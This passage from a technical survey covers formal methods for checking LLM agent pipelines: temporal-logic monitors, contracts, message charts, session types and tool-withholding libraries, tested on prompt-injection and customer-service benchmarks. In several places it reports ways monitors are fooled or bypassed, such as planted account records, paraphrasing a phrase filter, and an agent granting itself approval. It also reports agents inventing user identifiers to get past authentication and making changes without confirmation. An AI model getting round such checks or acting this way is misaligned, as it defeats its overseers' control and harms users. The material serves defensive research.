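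*Linear temporal logic* describes sequences of events. The original version concerns infinite sequences, but agent runs end, so the work on agents mostly uses a version for finite traces. A formula is true or false at a position in the trace. The simplest formulas name an event, so "send" is true wherever the event is a send. Operators build larger formulas from these:

- $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ (next): there is a next event, and $\varphi$ holds there.
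- $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later event.
- $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later event.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ (until): $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every event before that.

For example, Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write $\mathbf{G}(\text{search} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{cite})$ for the rule that a citation must follow every search.

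Many rules for agents are easier to state by looking backwards from an action. Past-time logic adds $\mathbf{O}\varphi$ (once), which means that $\varphi$ holds now or held at some earlier event, and $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$ (since). The second is true at position $i$ if

$$\psi \text{ holds at some } j \le i, \text{ and } \varphi \text{ holds at every } k \text{ with } j < k \le i.$$

*First-order* temporal logic extends these formulas by letting events carry data, so a rule can require that the account in a payment is one the agent has seen before. *Metric* temporal logic adds time limits. For example, with time in hours, $\mathbf{O}_{[0,24]}\,\text{consent}$ is true only if someone consented within the past 24 hours.

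### A pass before every send

The example pipeline's main rule is that the user never receives an answer the checker has not passed. A natural first attempt is

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{send} \to \mathbf{O}\,\text{pass}).$$

Now suppose that a model chooses the order of the steps. After the checker passes an answer, the model decides to improve the wording, calls the combiner again and sends the result. The trace ends with combine, pass, combine, send. A pass did occur before the send, so the formula accepts the trace, although the checker never saw the answer that the user received. The rule has to exclude a new answer after the pass:

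$$\mathbf{G}(\text{send} \to (\neg\text{combine}\;\mathbf{S}\;\text{pass})).$$

| Event | A pass has occurred | No combine since the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| combine | false | false |
| pass | true | true |
| combine | true | false |
| send | true, so the first rule accepts | false, so the second rule rejects |

A *monitor* for the second rule needs to remember only one bit. "Since" is true now if $\psi$ is true now, or if $\varphi$ is true now and "since" was true one event ago. This gives a short program:

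```
ok = false
for each event:
    if event = pass:             ok = true
    if event = combine:          ok = false
    if event = send and not ok:  report a violation
```

Other past-time formulas can be monitored the same way, with one bit for each part that refers to the past. A formula about the future compiles to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as it reads events. The automaton can be very large, so Xiao and colleagues don't build it in full. After each event, their monitor rewrites the formula to state what the remaining events must satisfy, and the work per event doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

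The mistake in the first formula is easy to make. Xiao and colleagues list a rule that an agent must ask for confirmation again after it reads untrusted content and before it sends anything. The printed formula is

$$(\neg\text{send}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{confirm}) \lor \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{send},$$

which also accepts a run that confirms, then reads the untrusted content, then sends. AgentLTL has a ready-made `Before` test that compares only the first occurrence of each event, so it would accept the bad trace in the example too.

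If events carry data, the rule can refer to the answer itself:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall q, a\,(\text{send}(q, a) \to \mathbf{O}\,\text{pass}(q, a)).$$

This version rejects the bad trace because the second answer never passed. It also catches changes to the text that the scaffold didn't log as a combine. The formula includes the question, so a scaffold serving two users can't send one of them an answer that the checker passed for the other. The `CheckedAnswer` type allowed this. The monitor now has to store every question-answer pair that has passed. The formula still permits sending the same answer twice, which $\mathbf{G}(\text{send} \to \neg\mathbf{X}\mathbf{F}\,\text{send})$ rules out.

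### Verdicts before the run ends

The trace "combine, pass, combine, send" is a *bad prefix* for the corrected rule, because no later event can repair the violation. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, so a monitor can in principle report the violation during the run. A liveness property such as "every question eventually gets an answer" has no bad prefix, because the answer could still come.

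Xiao and colleagues therefore use four verdicts: permanently true, permanently false, true for now and false for now. After a question and before any send, the liveness property is false for now, and this verdict becomes final only when the run ends. With a deadline, a property can become permanently false during the run. "The user gets an answer before a sixteenth model call" has a bad prefix, because a sixteenth call without an earlier send violates it regardless of what follows.

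The difference also limits enforcement, because a monitor can block a forbidden call but can't make the agent take a missing step. At the end of a session, Xiao and colleagues' monitor reminds the agent of any unmet obligations and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act. In the example pipeline, a reminder after the third fail wouldn't help, because the scaffold has no passed answer to send.

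### The same answer by different routes

AgentLTL applies first-order temporal logic to tool calls. Each event records the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the trace. Ready-made tests cover which tools the agent called, how often, with what arguments and in what order, and developers can add their own tests. A rule can range over values in the trace, such as every file the agent opened. Each rule has a weight, and a run's *compliance score* is the weighted share of rules that it satisfies.

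The paper's opening example shows why such a score is useful. Two runs of a coding agent give the same correct answer to a question about a code repository. In one, the agent searches the repository and reads a file, while in the other it answers from memory and calls no tools. A test of the answer can't distinguish them, but the second run would go wrong without warning if someone had changed the code. The second run also breaks all three of the example's rules: a search must come before the answer, the agent must open a file, and every name in the answer must appear in some tool's output.

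Elkoussy and Perez tested the third rule on 1,917 runs. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly about half the time, but none of its correct answers satisfied the rule. This is weak evidence that the model was relying on memory. A second model judged whether each trace supported its answer, and its judgements agreed with the rule in 77.6 per cent of cases, compared with about 75 per cent expected by chance. The published figures imply that the rule rejected about three fifths of the answers that the judge considered supported. The rule also counts refusals as successes, because they contain no names to check.

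The main benchmark uses made-up arithmetic tools and tells the model which procedure to follow. Seven models each made 360 runs without enforcement and 360 under each of two forms of it. "Block and warn" refuses a forbidden call but lets it through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. "Block and stop" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Five of the seven models show the range:

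| Model | Correct answers, no enforcement | Compliance, no enforcement | Block and warn | Block and stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually answered correctly but often broke the procedure, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed it better but was usually wrong. Most violations involved the order of calls. Some may be harmless, because the rules come from one reference run per task. A model loses points for making several calls at once if the reference run made them one by one. Block and warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and raised accuracy by about two points on average.

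The score can also serve as a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simplified tasks. Half of the reward came from compliance, and the rest from correct answers and closeness to the reference run. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13 to 57 per cent and compliance from 0.56 to 0.78, while the average number of calls fell from 50 to 9. On two kinds of task left out of training, accuracy rose from 8 to 46 per cent. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the compliance score. Training on a formula also creates the incentive problem from the analysis of causal influence diagrams, because the model is rewarded for anything that satisfies the formula, including a refusal where the rule only checks names.

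### Replaying recorded attacks

A rule about past events can be checked only as well as those events were recorded. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, on traces that other researchers had published. Some traces came from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, and others from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which tool calls that look harmless individually combine to cause harm.

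The study used five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying, exporting data, or changing a device or setting. At least one rule flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC attacks and 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. The rules also flagged 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless runs, which is too many for automatic blocking.

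The problem lay in the traces rather than the monitoring software, since an independently written monitor and a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof flagged the same number of STAC attacks. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, because the user writes one message and the agent then works alone. "Risky and not yet approved" therefore meant the same as "risky", and a list of keywords would have given the same results. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where users talk with the agent throughout, 52.5 per cent of traces contain an approval before the agent changes anything. The attack traces also lack timestamps, so the timed rules could be tested only on logs written for the study.

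Rules that use data did better. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, one such rule flags a payment only if the recipient's account hasn't appeared in earlier account records. Compared with flagging every payment, this cut false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79 to 70 per cent. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, though across 700 harmless runs from many models the rule removed 75 false alarms.

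It also gave attackers a new target. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record, the monitor missed 94 per cent of the payments it had previously flagged. They fixed this by changing the rule to accept an account number only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and the other results didn't change. The two rules give the same results on the original traces, so a benchmark without this attack can't show which is safer. The stronger rule still fails if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

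### Contracts between an agent and its surroundings

An agent can break a rule because something else failed first. Xiao and colleagues handle this with *contracts*, which pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. A run satisfies the contract if

$$\varphi_{\text{assumption}} \to \varphi_{\text{guarantee}}.$$

For example, if a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. In the example pipeline, the assumption could be that the checker always replies with pass or fail, and the guarantee could be the rule about sending. If the checker replied with something else, the monitor would report a broken assumption rather than a fault in the scaffold.

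Their system, ContrAgent, compiles each contract into a monitor that can block calls during a run or score a finished trace. The customer-service experiment covered seven domains with 40 tasks each. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks left undone |
|---|---|---|
| No policy given | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
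| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

Contracts were as strict as the second model without blocking most legitimate work. The test favoured them, though, because the researchers built them from the explicit constraints that the benchmark supplies for each policy. When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts caught only 75 per cent. Perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded would have added 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the remaining misses to missing rules. On AgentDojo, contracts cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent across 22 models. But the list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have.

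The choice of rules affects results more than the choice of logic. On R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records, the five approval rules flagged 24 per cent of the unsafe records, while contracts based on the benchmark's own list of risks caught 87 per cent. A single rule can also have a large effect on a score. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed no task four times in a row without breaking a rule. In almost all of its successful runs, it broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 19 to 59 per cent of tasks four times in a row without a violation, depending on the domain.

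### Rates, reachability and comparisons between runs

Ordinary temporal logic has no arithmetic, so it can't directly express a requirement such as "at most 5 per cent of the last 1,000 runs ended without an answer". In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that a rate over a moving window needs either a finite encoding or a richer language that can count and calculate. MonPoly's language has a counting operator that can express "no more than two commands to a device within six hours".

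*Containment* is harder to express. If a medical record may move only among approved computers, and an agent can open new connections between computers during a run, the rule must exclude every chain of connections, of any length, from the record to a forbidden computer. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that no single formula of metric first-order temporal logic can express this rule for networks of every size. If the network has a known maximum size, a long formula can list the possible chains.

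Their solution for a simulated medical evacuation agent combines three monitors: one searches the network and the map, one checks order and timing, and one checks text for sensitive content. Each monitor alone let seven of nine attacks succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three together stopped every attack and allowed all nine harmless runs. However, the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, and the text monitor only matches a fixed list of phrases, so an attacker could evade it by paraphrasing.

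A third kind of requirement compares runs. In factored cognition, for example, the first answer shouldn't depend on the second subquestion. A violation consists of two runs that differ only in the second subquestion but give different first answers, so no single trace can violate the requirement. Such requirements are called *hyperproperties*, and Elkoussy and Perez list them among those AgentLTL can't express. A monitor can check a substitute, such as whether the second subquestion's text appears in the first answerer's prompt, but the splitter could still pass on the same information in other words.

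### Adding chance to the logic

Temporal logic can describe a wrong answer reaching the user but not how likely that is. *Probabilistic* temporal logics can also express a bound on that probability, and a *probabilistic model checker* calculates whether a model of the system satisfies the bound. The usual model is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another.

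For the earlier numerical case, the chain has a state for each of the three attempts and three final states: right, wrong and no answer. A failed check leads to the next attempt or, after the third, to "no answer". The probability that a run ends in "wrong" is about 0.27, as calculated earlier, so the chain satisfies $P_{\le 0.3}[\mathbf{F}\,\text{wrong}]$ but not $P_{\le 0.25}[\mathbf{F}\,\text{wrong}]$. This calculation is exact for the chain, but its accuracy for the real pipeline depends on how well the chain's probabilities were estimated. The chain also assumes that only the current state affects what happens next. A real agent's behaviour depends on everything in its prompt, and a small chain leaves out much of that. When a chain is too large to solve, *statistical model checking* estimates the probability from sampled runs.

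Probabilistic methods are rare for agents. In their survey of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues found only one that used them, compared with 13 based on temporal logic. The counts are approximate, because a repeat search found ten eligible papers that the first had missed, including another probabilistic system. The surveyed system, ProbGuard, learns a Markov chain from past runs and estimates the risk of a future violation. In driving simulations it warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. In household tasks it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and agents still completed 80 per cent of the tasks.

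### One trace and all traces

A monitor's report of no violation covers only one run, so 300 such reports support the same kind of statistical bound as 300 passed tests. To prove that no run can break a rule, a *model checker* explores every combination of program state and monitor state that a run could reach.

The example pipeline satisfies the corrected rule on every run because its code sends only after a pass, with no combine in between. If a model chooses the order of the steps, any step can follow any other, and the search finds the trace combine, pass, combine, send, which breaks the rule. AgentProof, one of the surveyed systems, checks fixed workflows this way. In a sample of 18 workflows, 55 per cent failed a rule requiring human approval. The tool checks workflows of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second.

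A monitor that *blocks* calls can extend a safety guarantee to agents that choose their own steps. If it refuses every send that would break the rule, no run of the agent and monitor together can break the rule. The guarantee holds only if every route to the user goes through the monitor. In the medical evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a record on a forbidden computer without triggering the check. The agent could also grant itself the approval a rule required. They fixed both faults, neither of which was visible in the formulas.

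Blocking can also leave an agent unable to finish its work. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with two open-weight models in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they often invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. Nobody has replicated these figures, and the survey gives them its lowest certainty rating. Results were better where agents had a permitted alternative. Agent-C, which steers the model to a permitted call while it is still generating output, raised GPT-5's task completion from 66 to 71 per cent. In 400 simulated evacuations, blocking reduced violations from 77 per cent to zero, but also reduced successful deliveries of the medical record from 100 to 85 per cent. Deliveries failed only when no permitted destination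 was within reach.

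## Pipelines as conversations between agents: message charts and session types

A trace lists events in one order, but the events of agents running at the same time have no single order. Their calls overlap, the order in the log depends on which server replied faster, and each agent learns about the others' events only through messages. An alternative is to specify the conversation by stating which agent sends which kind of message to which other agent, and what each must receive before it acts. The specification doesn't restrict how the messages are worded.

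This division suits language models because some failures come entirely from how agents exchange messages. Two agents that each wait for the other's message will wait forever, however good their replies would have been. *Position* (2026) argues that many coordination failures between agents are faults that programmers know from parallel programs and databases. Slow model calls make them worse, because other agents can change shared data while a call is running. Computer scientists have known for decades how to prevent many of these faults, and their proofs don't depend on what the messages contain. A developer who has proved a protocol correct can therefore replace a model or rewrite every prompt without repeating the proof.

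Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, used the dining philosophers problem, a standard problem from 1965, to test how much the protocol matters. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone takes the left fork at once, the result is a *deadlock*, in which each agent waits for a fork that another holds and nobody can eat. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 per cent of runs. The rate fell to zero when the agents discussed their plans for three rounds before each move, but a single round made almost no difference. The rate also fell to zero when the prompt told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. Across five models, rates under the original protocol ranged from 25 to 90 per cent. The samples were small, at 20 or 30 runs each. The benchmark also counts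 a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody can eat, although an agent could still put a fork down.

### Causal order and message sequence charts

In the example pipeline, the scaffold can run both answerers at once, so the first subanswer may appear before the second in one run's log and after it in another's. Neither event causes the other, so the order doesn't matter. But a rule that the second answerer must finish after the first would still hold for some logs and fail for others.

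Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) replaced the single order of events with a partial order, in which one event precedes another only if the first could have affected the second. Lamport drew on special relativity, where observers can disagree about which of two events happened first.

A *message sequence chart* draws this partial order. Each agent has a vertical *lifeline* with its events in order from top to bottom, and each message is an arrow from one lifeline to another. One attempt of the example looks like this:

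```
Splitter   Answerer 1   Answerer 2    Combiner      Checker
   |            |            |            |            |
 split          |            |            |            |
   |----s1----->|            |            |            |
   |----s2------------------>|            |            |
   |----s1,s2---------------------------->|            |
   |          answer       answer         |            |
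   |            |----a1------------------>|            |
   |            |            |----a2----->|            |
   |            |            |         combine         |
   |            |            |            |-----a----->|
   |            |            |            |          check
```

Write $e \to f$ if $f$ is the next event after $e$ on the same lifeline, and $e \lhd f$ if $e$ sends a message and $f$ receives it. The *causal order* is the transitive closure

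$$\prec \;=\; (\to \cup \lhd)^{+},$$

so $e \prec f$ if a path of such steps leads from $e$ to $f$. In a valid chart, every receipt has a matching send and no path leads back to its start.

No path connects the two `answer` events, so they are *concurrent*, and the chart represents every log consistent with its arrows. The chart also shows that, within an attempt, the first answerer receives only `s1`, which is part of the factored design. Letting the first answerer read the second's work would require another arrow.

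### One workflow, many local programs

A chart shows one run. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, define a language that describes all of a system's runs in a single *global workflow*. It consists of messages, local actions, conditionals and loops. Every conditional or loop has an owner, the one lifeline that decides which way it goes. A local action can be a model call, a tool call or a human decision, and the language treats each as a function with declared types and unknown behaviour. In lightly simplified notation, the example pipeline becomes:

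```
while (verdict = fail and tries < 3) @ Checker do
    act Splitter:   (s1, s2) = split(q)
    msg Splitter(s1)     -> Answerer1(s1)
    msg Splitter(s2)     -> Answerer2(s2)
    msg Splitter(s1, s2) -> Combiner(s1, s2)
    act Answerer1:  a1 = answer(s1)
    act Answerer2:  a2 = answer(s2)
    msg Answerer1(a1)    -> Combiner(a1)
    msg Answerer2(a2)    -> Combiner(a2)
    act Combiner:   a = combine(q, s1, a1, s2, a2)
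    msg Combiner(a)      -> Checker(a)
    act Checker:    verdict = check(q, a)
    act Checker:    tries = tries + 1
exit
    if (verdict = pass) @ Checker then
        act Checker: send(a)
```

The splitter, combiner and checker lifelines start with `q`, and the checker also starts with `verdict = fail` and `tries = 0`. Each lifeline is scaffold code around a model, so the scaffold still triggers the send tool.

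*Projection* turns this workflow into a separate program for each lifeline by keeping only the statements that involve it. The first answerer's program is:

```
while (continue) <- Checker do
    receive s1 <- Splitter
    a1 = answer(s1)
    send a1 -> Combiner
exit
    stop
```

Projection adds the message in the first line, which isn't in the global workflow. Only the checker's lifeline has the information that decides whether another attempt follows, so every lifeline in the loop gets a message with that decision. Without it, an answerer that had finished one subquestion couldn't determine whether to wait for another.

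A set of local programs is *deadlock-free* if every partial run can be extended to a complete one. Bollig and colleagues prove that projection always produces deadlock-free programs. The proof is difficult because some agents may start the second stage of a workflow while others are still in the first. Its central lemma shows that the first stage can always be completed consistently with whatever work has begun on the second. Bollig and colleagues also prove that the projected programs have exactly the runs that the global workflow allows, once the added control messages are removed. They checked all these proofs in Lean, and the results apply to any well-typed workflow, including one that a model writes during a run.

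A chart can also show what a review step can prevent. In one example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and then immediately to an executor. The final summary waits for the review, but the execution doesn't, so the reviewer can't stop a bad plan from being executed. If the developer puts the execution causally after an approval, projection preserves that order in the running system.

The proofs assume that every model call, tool call and human decision returns and that every loop ends. If the second answerer's server never replies, the real run is stuck, even though it still counts as completable under the theorem. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. The theorem also guarantees only that a completion exists, not that the software's scheduler will give every agent its turn.

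The proof covers only waiting that the workflow represents. If two agents each lock a file through a tool and then wait for the other's file, the chart shows two tool calls that never return, but the proof assumes that tool calls return. The proof would also miss the philosophers' deadlock if the agents picked up forks through tools and waited inside those calls. Agents must therefore exchange data as messages for projection to help with the shared-data faults that *Position* describes.

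### What an agent could have learned

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends the language with conditions for decisions that depend on events elsewhere in the workflow. In the main example, a committer may merge a software patch only if a test runner has passed it. The committer receives a report that the tests passed. A further test then fails, but the committer decides before that report arrives. A monitor that reads a log ordered by sending time finds the failure before the decision and blocks the merge. A formula of Causal Past Logic refers only to events that causally precede the decision, so it allows the merge.

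The patch is still broken, and someone who audits the complete log afterwards should count the merge as a mistake. But an agent can apply a rule during the run only to information that has reached it. The logic adds two expressions to the past-time operators described earlier:

- $@A.x$ is the value of variable $x$ at agent $A$'s latest *visible* event, the last one that causally precedes the current event or is the current event itself.
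- $@A(\varphi)$ means that $\varphi$ holds at that event of $A$.

The operator $\mathbf{S}$ (since) now follows one agent's own events instead of a shared log. The committer's condition on the tests is

$$@\text{Tests}.\text{version} = \text{version} \;\land\; @\text{Tests}\big((\text{status} \neq \text{failed} \land \text{status} \neq \text{pending})\;\mathbf{S}\;\text{status} = \text{passed}\big).$$

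The first part requires the visible result to be for the version now up for merging. The second part requires a pass with no visible failure or restart after it.

For the example pipeline, take the condition "the combiner has received both answers from this attempt." The projected program satisfies it automatically because it waits for both. The condition matters if a developer lets the combiner give up on a slow answerer, since a late answer from the first attempt can then arrive during the second. Suppose the splitter numbers the attempts and sends the number with its messages. When an answerer starts work, one event stores this number and sets its status to "pending". When it finishes, the status becomes "answered". The combiner then evaluates

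$$\begin{aligned} &@\text{Answerer1}.\text{attempt} = \text{attempt} \;\land\; @\text{Answerer1}(\text{status} = \text{answered}) \\ \land\; &@\text{Answerer2}.\text{attempt} = \text{attempt} \;\land\; @\text{Answerer2}(\text{status} = \text{answered}). \end{aligned}$$

In words, each answerer's latest event visible to the combiner belongs to the combiner's current attempt, and the answerer had finished its answer by that event. An answerer sends the combiner only its answer, so the combiner can see none of the answerer's events until an answer arrives. In a pipeline this small, the combiner could instead compare attempt numbers attached to the answers. The logic is more useful when reports travel through other agents or arrive out of order.

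Each agent can evaluate these formulas without the whole log. Its monitor keeps a *vector clock*, which counts the visible events of every agent. It also keeps a table of the truth values and variables that the formulas need from each agent's latest visible event. Every message carries a copy of both. The receiving monitor compares the counts and keeps the more recent row for each other agent. Information can therefore pass through other agents, and an old message can't overwrite newer information.

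Bollig proved that this local calculation always gives the truth value that the logic's definition assigns, and checked the proof in Lean. The Lean proof covers an abstract version of the monitor but not its finite tables or the bounds on their size. It also assumes that each message arrives with the data its sender attached. The monitor's overhead is small compared with a model call. Monitoring the full merge condition, which includes a security scan, took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In the largest test, with 8 agents and 128 tracked variables, the monitor added 58 kilobytes to each message.

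Operators are easy to misplace. In three runs, Bollig had a coding agent using GPT-6 Astra write a condition that needed "since". In one run, the agent first put "since" outside the $@$, so the formula followed the wrong lifeline's history. The agent's own tests exposed the mistake.

### Session types and typestate

A *session type* describes one participant's side of a conversation. Honda, Yoshida and Carbone (2008), in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*, give this type for someone buying a book:

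```
!string; ?int; ⊕{ok: !string; ?date; end,  quit: end}
```

Here `!` marks sending a value, `?` receiving one, and `⊕` making a choice. The buyer sends a title and receives a price, then either sends an address and receives a delivery date, or quits. With two participants, the seller's type is the buyer's with sending and receiving swapped. This swap doesn't work for three or more participants, so Honda and colleagues write one *global type* and project it onto each participant to get that participant's own type. Programmers then write the programs separately, and a type checker compares each with its projected type. Programs that pass never receive a message of the wrong kind, don't deadlock within the session, and follow the declared sequence.

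Leaving out who is at the other end, the first answerer in the example has the type

```
μt. &{again: ?Subquestion; !Subanswer; t,  stop: end}
```

where `&` leaves the choice to the other side and `t` returns to the point marked `μt`. Types for the combiner have to keep the two answerers apart. Messages from different senders can arrive in either order, so if both answerers used one channel, the combiner could attach an answer to the wrong subquestion. Both answers have type `Subanswer`, so their types alone wouldn't reveal the mix-up. Honda and colleagues' type system rejects this use of a channel, and Bollig and colleagues avoid it by giving each pair of agents its own. Session types usually also reject a global type if an agent that isn't told about a choice would have to behave differently in each branch. The control messages of Bollig and colleagues remove the need for that check.

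*Typestate* applies a similar idea to a single object, whose available operations depend on its current state. For example, a program can read a file only while the file is open. Both disciplines normally check a program before it runs. This is impossible for a model that chooses its own next action, so the scaffold has to enforce the model's side of the protocol during the run.

### Withholding tools in Concordat

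*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that does this for agents. The developer writes an agent as a class whose methods are its tools, and marks each method with the state it may be called in and the state it leads to. For example, a refund agent must verify the customer's identity, propose an amount and then wait for approval, which the model can request but only a person can grant. When the developer defines the class, Concordat checks that every state is reachable and can lead to a permitted ending.

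On each turn, the model receives only the tools that are legal in the current state, whereas a monitor like those described earlier lets the model choose a forbidden call and then blocks it. If the model names a missing tool anyway, the library returns an error before any of the tool's code runs. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer listed, so Sikaroudi added an explanation to the prompt.

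If a model chose the steps of the example pipeline, its protocol could be:

| State | Tool offered | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | splitter | split |
| split | both answerers, as one tool | answered |
| answered | combiner | drafted |
| drafted | checker | passed, or start after a fail |
| passed | send | sent |

The model can't rewrite an answer after it passes, because the combiner isn't available in that state. Three copies of the first four states, with a separate ending for a third fail, would enforce the limit on attempts. But the state doesn't record which text passed. If `send` takes the text as an argument, the model can supply different text, so `send` should take no argument and deliver the stored answer.

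Developers often extend an existing class, and an extension could bypass its rules. Concordat therefore compares each new class with its parent. It explores the new protocol's runs, ignores the added steps, and rejects the class if the parent doesn't allow the remaining sequence of steps. If a developer adds an `instant_refund` tool that leads straight to the state "refunded", the error message lists the steps that the parent requires first. Decisions that the parent assigns to a human must also stay with a human. However, the check compares only the names of tools and states, so a class would pass even if it added a tool whose code pays the customer but which leaves the agent in the state "start".

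Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, where the policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. In the main experiment, a model playing the customer refused to confirm the first time and told the agent to just do it, but said yes if asked again. These are the results:

| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
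| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The most informative figures are the standard agent's violations. In the first Haiku experiment, 8 of the 13 runs with an unconfirmed change still received full marks, because the booking ended up as the task required. With cooperative customers, the standard Haiku agent never broke the rule. Concordat's zero counts are less informative, because the library and the measurement use the same keyword test for a "yes", which would accept "yes, but not that one".

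Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant. With Haiku, the standard agent passed 13 runs that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of those, the Concordat agent had handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then told the Concordat agent to restate the change and ask again, and with gpt-4.1 it handed over fewer customers than the standard agent did. Because the model and the instruction changed at the same time, the experiment doesn't show which one reduced the handovers.

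### The content of the messages

Agents can follow a protocol exactly and still tell each other things that are false. In a medical workflow by Bollig and colleagues, two models assess a patient's notes separately, then exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit. The chart establishes that neither model has read the other's reasoning before its first verdict, but not that the agreed diagnosis is right. One model may have given way to the other. Agents' statements about their own plans can also be unreliable. Gemini agents took the action they had announced only 76 per cent of the time in the three-round discussions that eliminated deadlock among the philosophers.

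A protocol can at least control when a doubtful message starts to influence other agents. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol language in which each model output starts as "proposed". It becomes "validated" after it passes checks on its form, and "committed" once it meets a policy chosen by the developer, such as approval by a person. The paper acknowledges that these stages can't make an output certain.

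A protocol also doesn't explain why an agent would send honest content, or take part at all. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) adds choices and preferences to a protocol language so that each protocol also defines a game. In one example, a seller knows the quality of a book and sets its price, and the buyer sees only the price. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality. A seller who expects this charges a high price whatever the quality, and a buyer who anticipates the seller's strategy gives the price less weight. The protocol allows every message in these exchanges, and only the preferences explain why the price becomes less informative. Gopinathan and colleagues have a working solver for such games, but they have not yet proved that the translation from protocol to game is correct.

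## Whether a model call can be treated as a decision-maker

The preferences in Pact's games and the reward nodes in influence diagrams both assume that some part of the pipeline is pursuing a goal. Probabilistic programs, types and temporal formulas don't need this assumption. If a model call isn't a decision-maker, an influence diagram that rules out an incentive to mislead the checker may be poor evidence about whether the call will mislead it.

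### Acting as if the reward still arrived

During training, the combiner's reward changes the model's weights. Developers usually freeze the weights before deployment. The combiner still writes answers and the checker still returns verdicts, but the combiner receives no reward, so the node `u` corresponds to nothing in the running system.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues argued that a frozen model may still act as if it were pursuing its training reward. If it does, the reward node is a fiction that gives correct predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. For example, one can predict a chess program's next move without reading its code by assuming that it wants to win and looking for the best move. The method is most useful in new situations. A record of the combiner's past answers may not help with an unfamiliar kind of question, but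 an analyst who assumes that the combiner wants its answers to pass only has to work out what the checker would pass.

The opposing view starts from the fact that a frozen model assigns a probability $P(a \mid \text{prompt})$ to each output, and reward doesn't appear in that expression. On this view, training has left the model with many habits that once earned reward, each tied to certain kinds of prompt. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers this view alongside two others, that powerful AI systems will pursue reward for its own sake and that they may acquire almost any long-term goal. All three kinds of system could do what training rewards, so developers can't tell from success in training which kind they have made.

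The policy $\pi$ in an influence diagram is a conditional distribution that maps observations to decisions. Calling a model a conditional distribution therefore doesn't determine whether it can be treated as a decision-maker. The disagreement is about how the model's distribution would change if the consequences of an answer changed.

### A causal test for agents

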